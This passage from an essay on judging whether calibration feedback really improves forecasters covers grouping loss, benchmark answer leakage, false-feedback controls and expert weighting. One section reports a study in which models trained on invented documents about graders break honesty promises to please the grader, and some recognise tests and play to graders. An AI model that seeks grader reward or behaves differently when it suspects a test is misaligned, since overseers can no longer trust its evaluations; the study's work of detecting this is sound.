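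Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because it gives the same new number to every case that had the same old one. The assessor can reduce that loss only by distinguishing cases it used to treat alike.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but an evaluator can estimate a minimum for the grouping loss:

1. Collect the cases that received similar forecasts, and divide them into two samples.
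2. In one sample, search for features that separate cases with different outcomes.
3. Split the other sample by those features, and compare how often the event happened in each part.
4. Subtract the differences that would arise by chance or from putting slightly different forecasts in the same bin.

Ann's old forecasts make such a split possible. Among the events she now puts at 40%, those she used to put at 90% happen 60% of the time, and those she used to put at 10% happen 20% of the time. Both rates differ from 40% by 0.2, so her grouping loss is at least 0.2² = 0.04, which equals the discrimination she gave up.

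Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on unusual pictures of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most had substantial grouping loss on these pictures, even after recalibration, but little or none on ordinary photographs like those in their training data. Similarly, a language model that assigned topics to questions had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but showed no sign of it on five topics it had been trained on. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence in their own answers, with different patterns for more and less popular subjects.

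A high estimate is a good reason to distrust a calibrated model's individual forecasts, but a low one is weak reassurance because the evaluator may have split the cases by the wrong features. A low estimate is even less reassuring if the test cases resemble the training data more than the real cases do.

### Held-out checks, and tests in other subjects

Held-out checks can reveal cosmetic improvement, because an assessor may improve only on the check it was trained on. For instance, when ArbitrageForecaster repaired contradictions between statements and their negations, errors on a conditional check more than doubled. The held-out checks should include some that a forecaster who always says 50% would fail. Spacing related questions apart also helps, as in the experiments on general knowledge.

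These checks still can't catch an assessor who is consistently wrong. They also become less informative when developers use them to choose between models. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a held-out check, that check has become part of the training, and the developer needs a new one.

Testing the assessor again a few months later, in another subject, can show whether feedback taught a general skill or just made the assessor less confident. The second subject should be one in which the assessor was already cautious, because an assessor who has only learned to be less confident will get worse there. But a failure to improve in another subject doesn't mean the assessor learned nothing, since knowledge of one subject, such as Renaissance art, may not help with forecasts in another, such as football.

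A further problem in testing models that forecast events is that a question that looks held-out may reveal its answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 asks a model a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the question must already have been resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer in this way. In a third set, generated from news articles, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

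Search tools can also leak information from after the date they are restricted to. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, though the date became politically important only in 2021. Some of the models' accuracy may also come from human forecasters, since a model that finds the current price on a prediction market can match them by copying it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price openly and measuring how much they improve on it. The safest test asks models to predict events that haven't happened yet.

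### Giving some assessors false feedback

If assessors respond to false feedback as strongly as to true feedback, they are following the feedback without judging it. Clauser and colleagues found that exam judges did this when they saw manipulated data. An evaluator could test calibration training the same way by showing some forecasters a graph from someone more overconfident than they are. If they lower their confidence as much as forecasters who see their own graphs, the training has taught them to follow whatever graph they are shown. For a model, an evaluator could train a second copy with the rewards shuffled at random among its answers. Any improvement that also appears in this copy can't come from information in the rewards about which answers are right.

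The false feedback has to be believable, because people may notice and ignore an absurd figure. True feedback can still be useful even if people shift just as much in response to false feedback, because trusting a reliable source will make them more accurate. Experimenters should tell participants afterwards which feedback was false, or they may carry the wrong lesson into their work.

A model can also learn reward-seeking, which means giving whatever answers its grader, the program that scores them during training, seems to reward. This is hard to detect because a model that tries to score well and one that tries to help the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on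 thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. If each copy then writes in the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified whom each model had learned to please.

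They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

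The later version's behavior depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the later version looked more honest than the earlier one, and an ordinary honesty test might have counted that as progress.

The study did not test calibration, but its method could. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward cautious probabilities while users want bold ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If both copies gave the kind of probabilities their graders reward, good calibration in tests would not guarantee good calibration in use.

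Some models, however, recognised the conflict as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break fewer promises than it had before reading them, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the relevant comparison is between the two copies. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works partly because no developer has yet used it in training. If developers did, it would no longer be a held-out check.

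### Recording which answers change

When a forecaster removes a contradiction, the evaluator should record which answer changed, in which direction, and the eventual outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. If they always lower the number the evaluator mentions last, they have learned how to satisfy the evaluator. If they usually change the less accurate answer, they are probably drawing on knowledge that their first answers didn't express.

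The average change in Brier score over many corrections is a better measure than the number of corrections that moved towards the outcome, because that count can miss real improvements. For example, if an event has a 50% chance, correcting a forecast from 60% to 50% improves the expected Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, but half the time the event happens and the correction has moved the forecast away from the outcome. The evaluator can then compare the average change with the gain from coherentization.

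Some warning signs are visible in the answers themselves, before anyone knows the outcomes:

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct probabilities, as Benson and Önkal saw after feedback | The assessor has stopped claiming more precision than it has | Round the old answers in the same way and see whether their calibration score improves as much |
| More answers near the base rate | The new questions are harder to predict | Ask the old version, or a control group, the same questions |
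| Nearly identical answers to unrelated questions, as in models trained on their own majority votes | The right answers happen to be similar | Change a fact that should change the answer, and ask again |
| More blank or nonsense answers with 0% confidence | The assessor doesn't know and is admitting it | Offer a reward for right answers alone and see whether accuracy recovers |

Most of these checks compare answers before and after feedback, so they miss an assessor whose answers were uninformative from the start. An assessor with a clever enough strategy could also avoid every sign in the table. For example, a forecaster who adds a little random variation to the base rate will give many different numbers that contain no information about the individual events, and this can be detected only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

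### When nobody knows the right answers

People often consult experts because no one can look up the answer. If the question is how much an ice sheet will melt by the end of the century, an evaluator can't wait for the outcome. Evaluators usually substitute reference questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn. For example, in a study of how people catch diseases from food, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella (the true number was 200).

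Reference questions are useful only if experts who do well on them also do well on the real ones. Roger Cooke's Classical Model depends on this because it weights experts by their scores on reference questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that researchers can seldom test this directly because they rarely learn the answers to the real questions. Instead, researchers set the experts' weights using about 80% of the reference questions and check how well the weighted forecasts do on the rest. With ten reference questions, they average the results over all 45 ways of choosing eight.

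Weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 42 of 49, which would happen by luck about once in five million attempts. The measure was the Classical Model's own combined score for calibration and informativeness. On the questions left out, the weighted forecasts were slightly worse calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54, but they scored higher overall because they were more informative. Colson and Cooke also cite an earlier analysis of 62 studies that used a measure unrelated to the weights. In 74% of its comparisons, the weighted forecast's middle estimate was closer to the true value.

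These results are good evidence that performance on some reference questions predicts performance on others, although Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both papers. Earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results. One found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could be due to chance, and a later one found no significant difference across 40 studies.

Those tests left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke say is unfair to weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands each way equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is 50%. If the researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails. Weights based on the probability each expert gave those tosses then favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives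 the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens to a missing head, so weighting looks bad whichever toss is left out. This is a fair objection to the earlier tests, but it doesn't show that weighting works everywhere. In one San Diego study, the weighted forecast looked better on the questions used to set the weights and worse on the questions left out, however many were left out.

Some experts may also have scored well by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping answers among the experts on each panel, 1,000 times per study, which removes any lasting differences in skill. If the differences were just noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of these shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. The researchers also estimate that differences between experts may be noise in about a fifth of panels, where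 weighting experts by performance would not help.

None of this shows that performance carries over from reference questions to the real ones. Cooke and colleagues warn that it might not, if the experts' performance differs because of something particular to the reference questions. The studies also compared different experts, whereas a test of feedback compares the same expert before and after. This matters because an afternoon of feedback may help only with questions like those practised, while a long career in glaciology probably helps with every question about ice.

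The reference questions should therefore resemble the real ones in subject, difficulty, base rate and time horizon. Cooke and colleagues suggest identifying a measurement that would settle the real question, even if no one can make it, then looking for similar measurements that have been made but not yet published. The expert or model being tested should not be able to tell which questions have known answers, since a model could then behave well only on those. It also helps to include reference questions with varying degrees of similarity to the real ones. If feedback improves the Brier score by 0.04 on questions like those practised, by 0.02 on less similar ones and not at all on the least similar, there is little reason to expect a gain on a real question that differs even more.

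If no good reference questions exist, an evaluator could still catch Ann, because she gives 40% to everything. But Ben now says 60% or 20% and Cara says 70% or 20%, and without outcomes nobody can tell which of them has learned something.
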